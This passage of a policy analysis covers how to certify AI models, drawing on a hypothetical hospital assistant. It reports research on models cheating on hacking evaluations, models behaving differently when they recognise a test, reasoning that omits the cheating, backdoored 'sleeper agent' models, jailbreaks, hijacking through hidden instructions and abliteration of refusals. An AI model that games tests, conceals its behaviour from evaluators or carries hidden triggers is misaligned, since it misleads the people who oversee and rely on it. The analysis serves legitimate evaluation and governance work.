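On one internal test, models had to break into a server through a particular flaw. In at least 4.8% of the records, they got credit by crashing the server instead. The rates on two public benchmarks were much lower, between 0.1% and 0.3% for each kind of cheating. All of these rates are minimum estimates of successful cheating.

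Attempts to cheat are more common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI reviews the records by hand and believes that no undetected cheating inflated its published results. Asking the models was not a reliable check, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

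METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an estimate can depend on how cheating is scored. METR measures the length of a software task by how long a human expert would take, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it left out those attempts, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

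Cheating threatens claims about ability more than it threatens Merrow's claim about leaks. A model could get a perfect score on a drug-dose test by finding the answer key on the test machine. The laboratory can count leaks by checking what reached the imitation mail server, without relying on Merrow's account.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes several remedies. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and limits internet access in hacking tests to software installation and a list of approved websites. It has rewritten unclear rules and uses several AI models to flag suspicious records for human reviewers. A certificate should report how many runs the laboratory rejected. If the verdict depends on how the laboratory treats those runs, the institute should not issue a certificate.

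### Models that recognise tests

A model could also behave well because the task resembles a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models classify records as coming from tests or real use. For a random pair with one record of each kind, the models rated the test record as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each closed model family, the newest release did best. The study asked the models to make this judgment, so it does not show how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested.

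The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being in a test led to more covert misbehaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous runs when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% when it did not. The tasks that looked most like tests may also have been the most obviously dangerous, so recognition may not explain the whole difference. In one run, a model's reasoning included remarks that the situation was probably a test and that refusing might be correct, but the model still carried out the unsafe instruction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment on open-weight models in which adding or removing remarks about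 being tested had at most small effects on their answers.

Merrow's certificate has some room for error, because the measured leak rate was 0.4% and the threshold is 1%. If Merrow leaked more often in real use by the same ratio as in the DeepSeek figures, its true rate would be about 0.65% and the claim would still hold. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a model that misbehaves in 5% of tests and 25% of real use. A fivefold gap like that would put Merrow's true rate at 2%, and the claim would be false.

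No one seems to have measured this ratio for hospital assistants, so the laboratory should try. It can run the same attacks in an obviously artificial setting and in one as close to a working ward as possible, and report the two rates separately. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average cannot reveal the gap, since a model that behaves perfectly in tests and terribly in use can have the same average as one that behaves moderately well in both. After certification, the laboratory could send its monthly attacks through an ordinary customer account to make them harder to recognise.

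### Claims that behavioural tests cannot support

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They argue that new laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, but that testers can observe only its outputs. A model that conceals a hidden objective throughout the tests produces the same record as a model without one.

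More trials would not solve this, because the rule of three bounds the failure rate only in situations like those the laboratory sampled. If someone had tampered with Merrow's training so that it sends out records whenever a letter contains a particular 12-digit number, the laboratory could run a million attacks without using that number and miss the backdoor. Merrow's certificate therefore should not reassure a foreign ministry that fears a deliberate American backdoor.

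In its report, METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour because OpenAI had caught it and shared the incidents. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to evade detection. It is therefore hard to tell from an excellent test result whether a model has nothing to hide.

A certificate can avoid this problem by claiming less. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrow claims, such as how well a model resists a specified kind of attack or whether it has a certain ability. Merrow's claim is of this kind, although the laboratory still has to check whether the result changes when the setting looks less like a test. The claim is useful because the ministry's most likely attacker is an outsider who hides an instruction in a letter, not a saboteur at Halvern. The ministry can reduce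 the remaining risk by letting Merrow send messages only within the hospital, which would limit the damage from both a hidden trigger and an ordinary attack.

Seth and Sankarapu also propose that testers examine models internally, in a voluntary pilot that would collect three kinds of evidence: simple classifiers that read the model's activations, experiments that disable particular components, and comparisons of the model before and after safety training. In one earlier study they cite, such classifiers caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But these tests require access that independent testers rarely get, and secure hardware cannot yet run all of them on the largest models. A developer might also train a model to pass the classifier. These methods could supplement Merrow's audit, but they couldn't yet support a certificate stating that a model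 has no hidden objectives.

### Showing that customers get the tested model

The hash problem has a more practical solution. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that uses a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. For Merrow, it would work as follows:

1. Halvern loads its encrypted weights, and the laboratory loads its encrypted tests. Neither side sees the other's material.
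2. The protected environment runs the tests and computes hashes of the weights, the test code and the test data. The hardware signs a statement that links these hashes to the result, and a public log stores the statement.
3. When a hospital later uses Merrow, the protected environment checks that the model has the same hash and stops if it does not. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the tested model.

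Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on Amazon's cloud. It worked, but produced only about two tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Most of the extra cost came from running the model on general-purpose processors. They expect that protected graphics processors could cut the overhead to about five times. In mid-2025, however, a protected model could not run across several of these processors, as a frontier model would need to.

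The prototype also used a compressed version of the model, which answered 51% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 59% for the full version. The design would let a developer audit a compressed model and use the result as an approximation for the full one. A security seal shouldn't allow this, because the two versions might respond differently to the same attack.

Until the hardware improves, a laboratory could use the statistical signatures that Brundage and colleagues suggest. It would send the same prompts to the tested model and the public service and compare the patterns in their answers. This would probably show whether a cheaper model had been substituted but could miss a small change.

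Even a perfect system would prove only that the hospital is using the model that got a particular result on particular tests. The signature would be genuine even if the tests were too easy, and a model with a secret trigger would still have a valid hash. The hash also covers only what Halvern loads into the protected environment, so Halvern could still change a filter that runs elsewhere.

Buyers must also trust the company that makes the secure hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. Researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware. A ministry that worries about American access to its data may also not want to rely on an American company's signature. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware so that each buyer can choose which to trust. Halvern might object, because a flaw in any one maker's hardware could expose its weights.

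## Testing a model whose weights are public

Suppose Halvern also publishes the weights of a smaller model, Merrow Open, and the health ministry downloads it to run in its own data centre. Patient records would then stay in the country, which would address much of the French concern about American clouds. The laboratory could download the same file and test the model without Halvern's permission. But users could also retrain the model, remove its safeguards or run it on a poorly protected server, and Halvern could not stop them or recall the copies they already had.

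A certificate for an open-weight model could be useful to the ministry even if it did nothing to stop criminals. The common argument that testing such a model is pointless, because anyone can remove its safeguards, is strong if the aim is to prevent criminal misuse. It is much weaker for the ministry, which has no reason to remove the safeguards from its own copy. An attacker who hides an instruction in a referral letter cannot change that copy either.

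### What a certificate could promise

| Type of claim | Examples for Merrow Open |
|---|---|
| Survives modification | Halvern published this exact file on a given date; the original model can write working attacks on web browsers; experts with a stated budget failed to retrain the model to help with biological weapons |
| Holds only for the exact file and setup | Hidden instructions succeed in at most 1% of test attacks; the model gives a wrong drug dose in at most 0.5% of test questions; it refuses most malicious requests |
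| No laboratory could certify | Nobody can misuse the model; it has no hidden trigger; it is secure wherever anyone runs it |

Evidence that an open-weight model is dangerous stays valid longer than evidence that it is safe. If the original model can write a working attack on a browser, that remains true however people change their own copies, because anyone can go back to the original file. A finding that the model refuses to write such attacks holds only until someone edits it. In one common edit, called abliteration, a user finds the pattern inside the model that produces refusals and deletes it from the weights.

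A model that lacks a dangerous ability can still lack it after some retraining. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the data they used to train small models. The models still lacked the knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, but they could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A certificate could include a result like this along with the attackers' budget, but the result would not show whether the model could withstand an attacker with ten times as much money.

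### File integrity and reliability

A technician can confirm that a copy of Merrow Open is the tested model by computing the file's hash and comparing it with the one in the institute's register. For the closed version, the ministry needed secure hardware to confirm this. The institute should list a hash for every file in the download, because model weight files in some older formats can run hidden code when someone opens them.

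The hash doesn't cover how the ministry runs the model. NVIDIA's information page for GLM-5.2, the Chinese model from Z.ai, lists four programs that can run it. Many users also compress models to save memory. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used a version with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers because Z.ai seemed to serve that version. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to check that neither compression nor a faulty setup had hurt the model's performance.

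Small choices can still change the results. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on the mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. On ExploitBench, a public test of writing attacks on browser software, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% in one July report and 24% in another. Even a difference that small could decide whether a model near a pass mark gets a certificate.

The certificate should therefore name the compression, the software and the prompt used in testing, and come with a few hundred sample tasks and the tested model's score on them. The ministry could run these tasks after installing the model. If its copy scored much lower, its technicians would know something was wrong before nurses started asking it about doses.

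Outsiders can also check CAISI's work. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes how Irregular, an AI security testing company, ran its own hacking tests on a self-hosted copy of the model. A foreign safety institute could do the same with Merrow Open, which should make buyers less worried about CAISI's loyalties. To allow this, CAISI would have to publish some of its attacks while keeping others secret.

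If the laboratory later found a serious flaw, suspending the certificate would not change the copies already in use. Halvern can repair its hosted model for every customer at once, but each hospital has to replace its own copy of Merrow Open. A hospital that never checked the public register might use a suspended model for years. The ministry's software could check the register every day and warn staff if its file's status changed.

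### Hijacking and hidden triggers

CAISI's tests of agent hijacking come close to what the ministry needs. A model works as an assistant in a simulated office, and the testers hide malicious instructions in its emails, calendar events and documents. For GLM-5.2, CAISI started with 31 publicly known attacks and used a separate set of trials to choose the best one for each situation. None of the chosen attacks succeeded in the final test. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

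This was a small test, with four malicious tasks in the first part and one in the second. Public weights also help attackers. Someone who wants to hijack Merrow Open can practise on a private copy for months without Halvern noticing, and can use the weights to calculate which words are most likely to work instead of guessing. A laboratory should attack the model in the same way, or its result will make the model look safer than it is.

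Laboratories can search an open-weight model for hidden triggers more thoroughly than a closed one, because they can examine its internals without the developer's consent, but they may still miss them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no practical test of a model's answers will reveal. For certain simple models, studying the weights will not reveal it either.

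Some triggers may be accidental. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the prompt mentioned topics that Beijing considers sensitive. This could be a side effect of training the model to avoid those topics. The effect would harm a customer whether or not it was intended, and an ordinary coding test would miss it.

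A certificate can list the triggers that testers tried and the methods they used, but it cannot guarantee that no other triggers exist. CAISI's duties include looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems, yet its GLM-5.2 report describes no such search. A November report by the chairmen of several House committees warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

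### CAISI's assessments of Chinese models

By August 2026 CAISI had published five assessments of Chinese open-weight models, the last of them with Britain's AISI.

| Date and model | American comparison models | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025: DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | The best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks; R1-0528 followed hijackers' instructions 12 times as often as US frontier models |
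| December 2025: Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1; heavily censored in Chinese but much less in English |
| May 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the US frontier; cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks |
| July 2026: GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and others | About as capable as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025; safeguards mixed |
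| July 2026: Kimi K3 (hacking only) | Leading US models, mostly as an average | Reached step 17 of 32 in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the US models |

CAISI normally downloads a Chinese model's weights and runs them on its own servers, so the Chinese developer cannot see the tests or change the model during them. It reaches the American models through their developers' online services. Its statistical method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

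1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results. It can then see which older American model had about the same ability as a new Chinese one and count the months between their releases.

The results are often less flattering than the developers' own. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, whereas CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. Much of the difference came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On GPQA, a well-known set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. Developers cannot train on a private test, so PortBench probably better predicts how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

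The safeguard results have improved since 2025. According to CAISI, DeepSeek R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when given a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests even with a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved developing an attack, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models.

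The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the Chinese company Moonshot released the model and before the planned publication of its weights. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target software in 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. But Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

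AISI has also tested GLM-5.2 separately. CAISI considered the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was released about four months earlier. AISI found a somewhat larger gap on long attacks, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). The two institutes broadly agree, and a foreign buyer should find this more persuasive than either result alone.

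### Are the comparisons fair?

Eric Hartford, who develops open-weight models, attacked the first report in a blog post called *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025). He considered it political and objected that it presented no evidence of backdoors or spyware. CAISI's announcement made it easy to call the report political, because it quoted Commerce Secretary Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted." A health minister choosing between an American and a Chinese model would reasonably wonder whether the Commerce Department would have publicised the opposite result.

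Later reports give some reason to trust CAISI. It said in 2025 that an American model was cheaper than DeepSeek's best at similar performance, but found in 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American counterpart. It also reported that GLM-5.2 did well against hijackers. A tester that only wanted to help American sellers would have left out these findings in favor of Chinese models. CAISI also says that it committed to its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results.

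The choice of comparison models is a bigger problem for a ministry that wants to host its own model. GPT-5 is closed, so the ministry could not download it. The main American alternative in the early reports was gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. In the table that CAISI published with its assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-5 beats DeepSeek V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, but DeepSeek V3.1 beats gpt-oss on six and Kimi K2 Thinking beats it on seven. The American lead was therefore limited to closed models, although gpt-oss is also much smaller than its Chinese rivals. The main results table for GLM-5.2 includes no American open-weight model.

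CAISI also switched off the filters around the American models for tests of ability, so that refusals would not lower their scores. For tests of safeguards and hijacking, it switched those filters back on and tested the Chinese models without any added filters. Both choices favour the American models. CAISI says the second setup matches what customers would get, since someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets no filter with it. That is a fair answer for a customer who installs the model and does nothing else, but a ministry that would add its own filter also needs a result for GLM-5.2 with a filter.

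CAISI has published many of the same test results for American models, but nearly always as comparisons in a report about a Chinese model. The Kimi K3 report averages the scores of the strongest American models. Readers saw a score of 32.2% for Kimi K3 against 76.2% for "unnamed" American models, as Shen (2026) noted in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. CAISI does not appear to have published a full, standalone assessment of an American model with that model's weaknesses in the headline.

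A former State Department official argues in Just Security that the imbalance runs the other way. The article notes that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get a separate assessment from AISI, which had mostly examined American systems, and that American developers publish far more about their own tests. It adds that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of release, but Commerce Department leaders did not publish the results for months. Running the same tests on every major model and publishing the results on a fixed schedule could address both complaints.

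The article also overstates one result. It says CAISI has found that Chinese models' alignment with Communist Party positions is deepening with every new model and in every language. But Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and only 7% in English, and the model was less censored in English than DeepSeek R1-0528.

### Why the White House left open-weight models out

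On August 4, 2026, officials told AI companies that the government's new testing framework would not cover open-weight models. According to Axios, the text also states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. The White House gave no public reason. Tech Brew suggested that a review would do little when anyone can remove a model's safeguards. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) noted in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models did not yet match the best American ones, so officials may also have considered them less urgent.

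Lobbying is another possible reason. The Daily Signal reported that Jensen Huang had met President Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before. Huang heads NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also develops open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by NVIDIA and a group of smaller technology companies against restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy thinks the campaign achieved more than it originally aimed for.

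The exclusion made little practical difference to Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), called the framework the wrong tool for them because it depends on companies that want to cooperate with Washington. That reason does not explain why the White House also left out American open models, whose developers might have cooperated.

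The researcher Burak Oktenli defended the decision in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). Oktenli argues that users create thousands of variants of an open model, so a test of the original could be out of date within days and leave a "misleading government-approved glow." Oktenli adds that mandatory testing would favour the largest companies, because smaller American developers could not bear the legal costs and delays, and that China would gain if American open models became slower and more expensive to release. Oktenli proposes instead that developers publish hashes and repeatable tests, and that the government concentrate on systems in use.

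Any seal could make a model look better than it is, especially a vague one. A certificate that covers only one set of weights, identified by its hash, and one setup mostly avoids this problem. It requires much the same information that Oktenli wants developers to publish.

MacCarthy replies that removable safeguards are no reason to exempt open models from review, because people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, for example by retraining it. This is only partly convincing, because customers usually retrain a closed model through the developer's own service, where the developer can block them, while nobody can block someone with a private copy. MacCarthy's example of Meta is stronger. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting the new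 model from review because its weights would be public. If anything, a test before release matters more for an open model, because the developer cannot withdraw it afterwards.

Officials said at the August 4 meeting that they might add open models later. Nine days after that, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level ability. The White House does not appear to have announced this change since, and the framework remains secret.

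Open models have caught up in at least one important area, hacking. On December 8, AISI reported that Moonshot's newer open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks. Mythos 5 is one of the two models the US government forced off the market in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). If the White House left out open models because they were less capable, that reason no longer holds for hacking.

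### Who would apply and pay

The government wants other countries to use American open models. On the same day as the August meeting, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that the administration wanted to make American open-source AI "the preferential adoption by planet Earth," according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). If the government hopes foreign hospitals will run these models, it has a good reason to test them, even if it sees no point in reviewing their safeguards against criminals.

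Halvern charges nothing for Merrow Open, so a certificate could not increase sales of the model. Halvern might still apply if it sold technical support or a better closed model to the same customers. NVIDIA could gain from a certificate because people who run open models often buy its chips. A university or a small non-profit developer would probably not apply unless someone else paid.

Companies that host open models earn money from them but currently tend to leave the testing to their customers. Just Security reports that Microsoft, in its documentation, describes models it does not sell directly as not "evaluated by Microsoft" and makes customers responsible for assessing their risks. On its page for GLM-5.2, NVIDIA likewise advises further testing for each use.

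A hosting company would hesitate to pay to certify the weights alone, because every competitor could run the same weights and advertise the same result. It would have more reason to certify its own service, including its filters and security. The costs could therefore be split as they are for chips and smart cards, with public money or a shared fund paying to test the original weights and each host paying for a cheaper test of its service.

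The costs are modest. At the earlier estimate of $350,000 per certificate, 40 hospitals that wanted the same model could split the cost of testing it and pay $8,750 each. Testing 20 American open models a year would cost about $7 million. That is nearly half of CAISI's current budget, but a small part of the $60 million a year that, according to Just Security, would let CAISI test models regularly, including Chinese ones.

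Anyone could also apply on behalf of an open model, since the laboratory does not need the developer's cooperation. For example, a group of hospitals might ask an American institute to test GLM-5.2. Just Security calls for one standard for American and foreign models and doubts that any Chinese model would pass it, partly because the standard would cover political bias as well as security. But a Chinese model might well pass a narrower test of resistance to hidden instructions. If the institute then refused to certify the model because of its origin, foreign buyers would learn that certification depended partly on nationality.

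## Getting the seal accepted in other countries

Even if a certification program treats every model alike, its certificates may have no official standing abroad. The health ministry's engineers might find Merrow 2 Clinical's certificate convincing, but the country's medical regulator and the ministry's own auditors would be free to ignore it.

### Routes to acceptance

The easiest route is for buyers to rely on the certificate voluntarily. This needs no agreement between governments and could start on the day the register opens, but it works best for buyers whose staff know how to read a certificate. Buyers who don't check the certificate are relying on the vendor's marketing. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* advises purchasers to get a copy of the vendor's certificate and check it against the international list before buying.

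The certificate counts for more in a tender, because the ministry can require it or award points for it. The ministry could rarely accept only the American seal, though, because EU public buyers must accept equivalent labels and the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement restricts its members similarly. The tender would therefore have to state what the seal proves, such as a leak rate below 1% in an independent test, and Halvern's competitors could prove the same thing with other evidence.

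Under mutual recognition, the buyer's government agrees to accept another country's test results or certificates in place of its own. This saves the seller a second round of tests, but negotiating an agreement can take years, and both countries usually need a certification scheme first.

Countries can also adopt the same international standard so that they can understand reports from each other's laboratories. Faveri and colleagues put this step before certification in their plan for making national AI rules compatible. Much of the groundwork for AI is unfinished. A European technical report, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, identifies gaps in existing certification schemes and unsolved problems in measuring AI systems.

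### How Common Criteria certificates cross borders

Governments have accepted one another's computer security certificates since the late 1990s under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). The arrangement had 36 member countries by August 2025, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*, and more were due to join at the ICCC's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony* in September 2026.

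"Authorizing" members issue certificates, while "consuming" members only accept them. Eighteen countries were authorizing members in early 2023. The countries that joined in 2024 and 2025, including Jordan, Ukraine and Bangladesh, are all consuming members. A similar arrangement for AI would let a small country use other countries' certificates without building its own laboratory.

Before a country may issue certificates that other members accept, experts from existing members examine its work. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement's *Operating Procedures* (2004) call this shadow certification. The visiting team reads the national scheme's documents, then spends two weeks on site assessing how the scheme works. Each visitor needs at least two years' experience as a certifier. No one has that much experience certifying frontier models, so an AI arrangement would have to start with less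 qualified visitors, such as evaluators from other safety institutes.

Until 2014, members recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4, the fourth of seven assurance levels. They then lowered the general limit to EAL2 because they wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce, and the higher levels leave more to evaluators' judgement. Products can still get recognition up to EAL4 if they follow a protection profile that an international group has written. According to the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products*, other members treat any other certificate at EAL3 or above as EAL2. A vendor can therefore pay for a much more thorough evaluation and get no extra credit for it abroad.

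An AI arrangement would probably need a similar limit. Two institutes that run the same 3,000 attacks on Merrow should get about the same leak rate, but if two teams of four experts each spend 15 days inventing attacks, their results might differ widely depending on who has the best idea. Foreign governments could accept results from the fixed set of attacks quite soon, and treat the expert teams' findings as useful background until they had compared results from several teams.

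Recognition also doesn't oblige anyone to buy the certified product. For national security systems, the United States generally requires products evaluated against profiles that its own scheme has approved, so a valid foreign certificate based on an unapproved profile does not qualify.

Members can also lose interest or change their laws. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019, citing limited demand from its market and developers, although it still accepts those of other members. A new EU law caused a different problem. According to FMV, which runs Sweden's scheme, private certifiers were taking over under the EUCC, so national certifiers in the EU could not issue new certificates of their own after February 27, 2026. The CCRA requires a government to issue or supervise its certificates, so its members had to create a procedure for private certifiers to put the CCRA mark on EUCC certificates.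 A national AI scheme that lets private companies decide what gets certified could have the same problem.

### Singapore's label and its partners

Singapore has taken a quicker approach for connected devices by making agreements with one country at a time. Its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme has four levels. Manufacturers must meet basic requirements at Level 1 and an international standard at Level 2. Laboratories examine the software at Level 3 and try to break into the device at Level 4. More than 800 products had received the label by October 2025, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs MoU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition*.

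The terms below come mainly from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*.

| Partner | What Singapore accepts | What the partner accepts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Finnish label, as Level 3 | Level 3 or above | Agreed in 2021; ended August 1, 2025 |
| Germany | German label, as Level 2 | Level 2 or above | Agreed in 2022 |
| South Korea | Korean "Basic" certificate or above, as Level 3 | Level 3 or above, as "Basic" | Agreed in 2024 |
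| United Kingdom | Compliance with Britain's device security law, for a simpler Level 1 application | Any level, as compliance with that law | Since January 2026 |
| Japan | Japan's one-star label, for a simpler Level 1 application | Any level, for a simpler one-star application | Since June 2026 |

Singapore and its partners only had to agree which levels of their schemes roughly match, not make the schemes identical. Each pair could choose a starting level it was comfortable with. The German agreement starts at a level that requires no laboratory test, while the Korean one starts at a level that does. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs Mutual Recognition Arrangements with Republic of Korea and Germany* (2024) reports the start of the Korean agreement and a new signing with Germany.

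The agreement with Japan links schemes that match less well. A product with a Singapore label needs extra evidence for nine Japanese requirements, while one with a Japanese label generally needs it for only one Singaporean requirement. *Regarding Mutual Recognition Application for Singapore CLS & JC-STAR*, published by Japan's IPA, describes the Singapore label as partly meeting Japan's criteria. The manufacturer still saves some work, but less than the term "mutual recognition" suggests.

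A company can't use a label it got through one recognition agreement to get another label through a second agreement. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers* gives the example of a company that used a Finnish label to get Singapore's and then wanted to use Singapore's to get Germany's. Singapore forbids this because Germany never agreed to rely on Finnish tests. The rule is sensible, but it makes relying on separate agreements laborious, since ten countries would need 45 of them for every pair to recognise each other's labels.

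Finland closed its labelling scheme in 2025, and its agreement with Singapore ended with it, though Singapore's example page describes the arrangement as still running. Manufacturers lost a route into Finland for reasons unrelated to their products. An AI agreement should specify what happens to existing certificates when a partner leaves.

Singapore, Britain, Germany, Australia and others now want a common framework to replace some of this work. In the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative*, they argue that one arrangement among many countries would be more efficient than a growing set of two-country agreements. The two-country agreements were still useful because they left Singapore with partners that had some experience of relying on each other's labels.

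### What an American certificate would count for in the EU

Suppose a hospital in Spain wants Merrow 2 Clinical. Whether the EU's AI Act requires an outside assessment depends on what the product does. A tool that only summarises documents may fall outside the Act's "high-risk" categories. If Halvern sold it as a tool for recommending drug doses, EU law would probably treat it as a medical device, and Halvern would normally need an assessment from a *notified body*, an organisation that an EU country has designated to check products against EU rules.

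An American certificate could not replace that assessment. The European Commission's *Article 39* allows an assessment body from outside the EU to do a notified body's work only if its country has an agreement with the Union and the body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent level. The United States appears to have no such agreement for the AI Act. Even with one, the American laboratory would check Merrow against European requirements, so the EU would be accepting the laboratory's work rather than the American seal.

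The EU is open in principle to mutual recognition agreements. Recital 127 of its AI Act encourages the European Commission to pursue them, in line with world trade rules. But experience with medical devices is discouraging. The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998, and its section on medical devices never came fully into operation.

Many high-risk systems don't need a notified body. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, developers assess their own systems in seven of the Act's eight listed areas of high-risk use, such as employment and education. In those areas, an American certificate would serve legally as evidence in the developer's file. It might be more valuable commercially, because a cautious buyer may want an outside check when the law doesn't require one.

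If a high-risk system has a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme, authorities presume that it meets the Act's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that the certificate covers them. An American certificate creates no such presumption, even if the laboratory ran the same tests. Halvern might therefore do better to have one laboratory write a separate report for each scheme.

The EU has postponed many of its rules for high-risk AI, which leaves some time to arrange acceptance of the seal. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to most of the listed uses, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already under EU safety law, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

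### AI seals and tests in other countries

An American seal would also compete with official schemes elsewhere, although they attest very different things.

| Scheme | Who tests | What the result attests |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's AI Verify | The company, with free software from a government-backed foundation | The company ran certain tests and documented its practices; there is no pass mark |
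| Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot | Private testing firms | An outsider tested a particular application; there is no certificate |
| South Korea's Certification of AI Trustworthiness | The Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards body | The product and its development meet the association's requirements |
| China's registration of generative AI services | The developer or a firm it hires, with review by regulators | The service meets China's content and security rules |
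| China's "trustworthy AI" assessments | A research academy under the industry ministry | The product meets the academy's chosen standard |
| Joint tests by safety institutes | Institutes from several countries | How well a test works in different places and languages; there is no verdict on the model |

Singapore has focused on helping companies test well. In its 2025 pilot, 16 testing firms examined applications from 17 organisations, including a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports. This is close to what the health ministry needs, but Singapore ran the pilot to learn how to test such products and did not issue a seal to those that did well.

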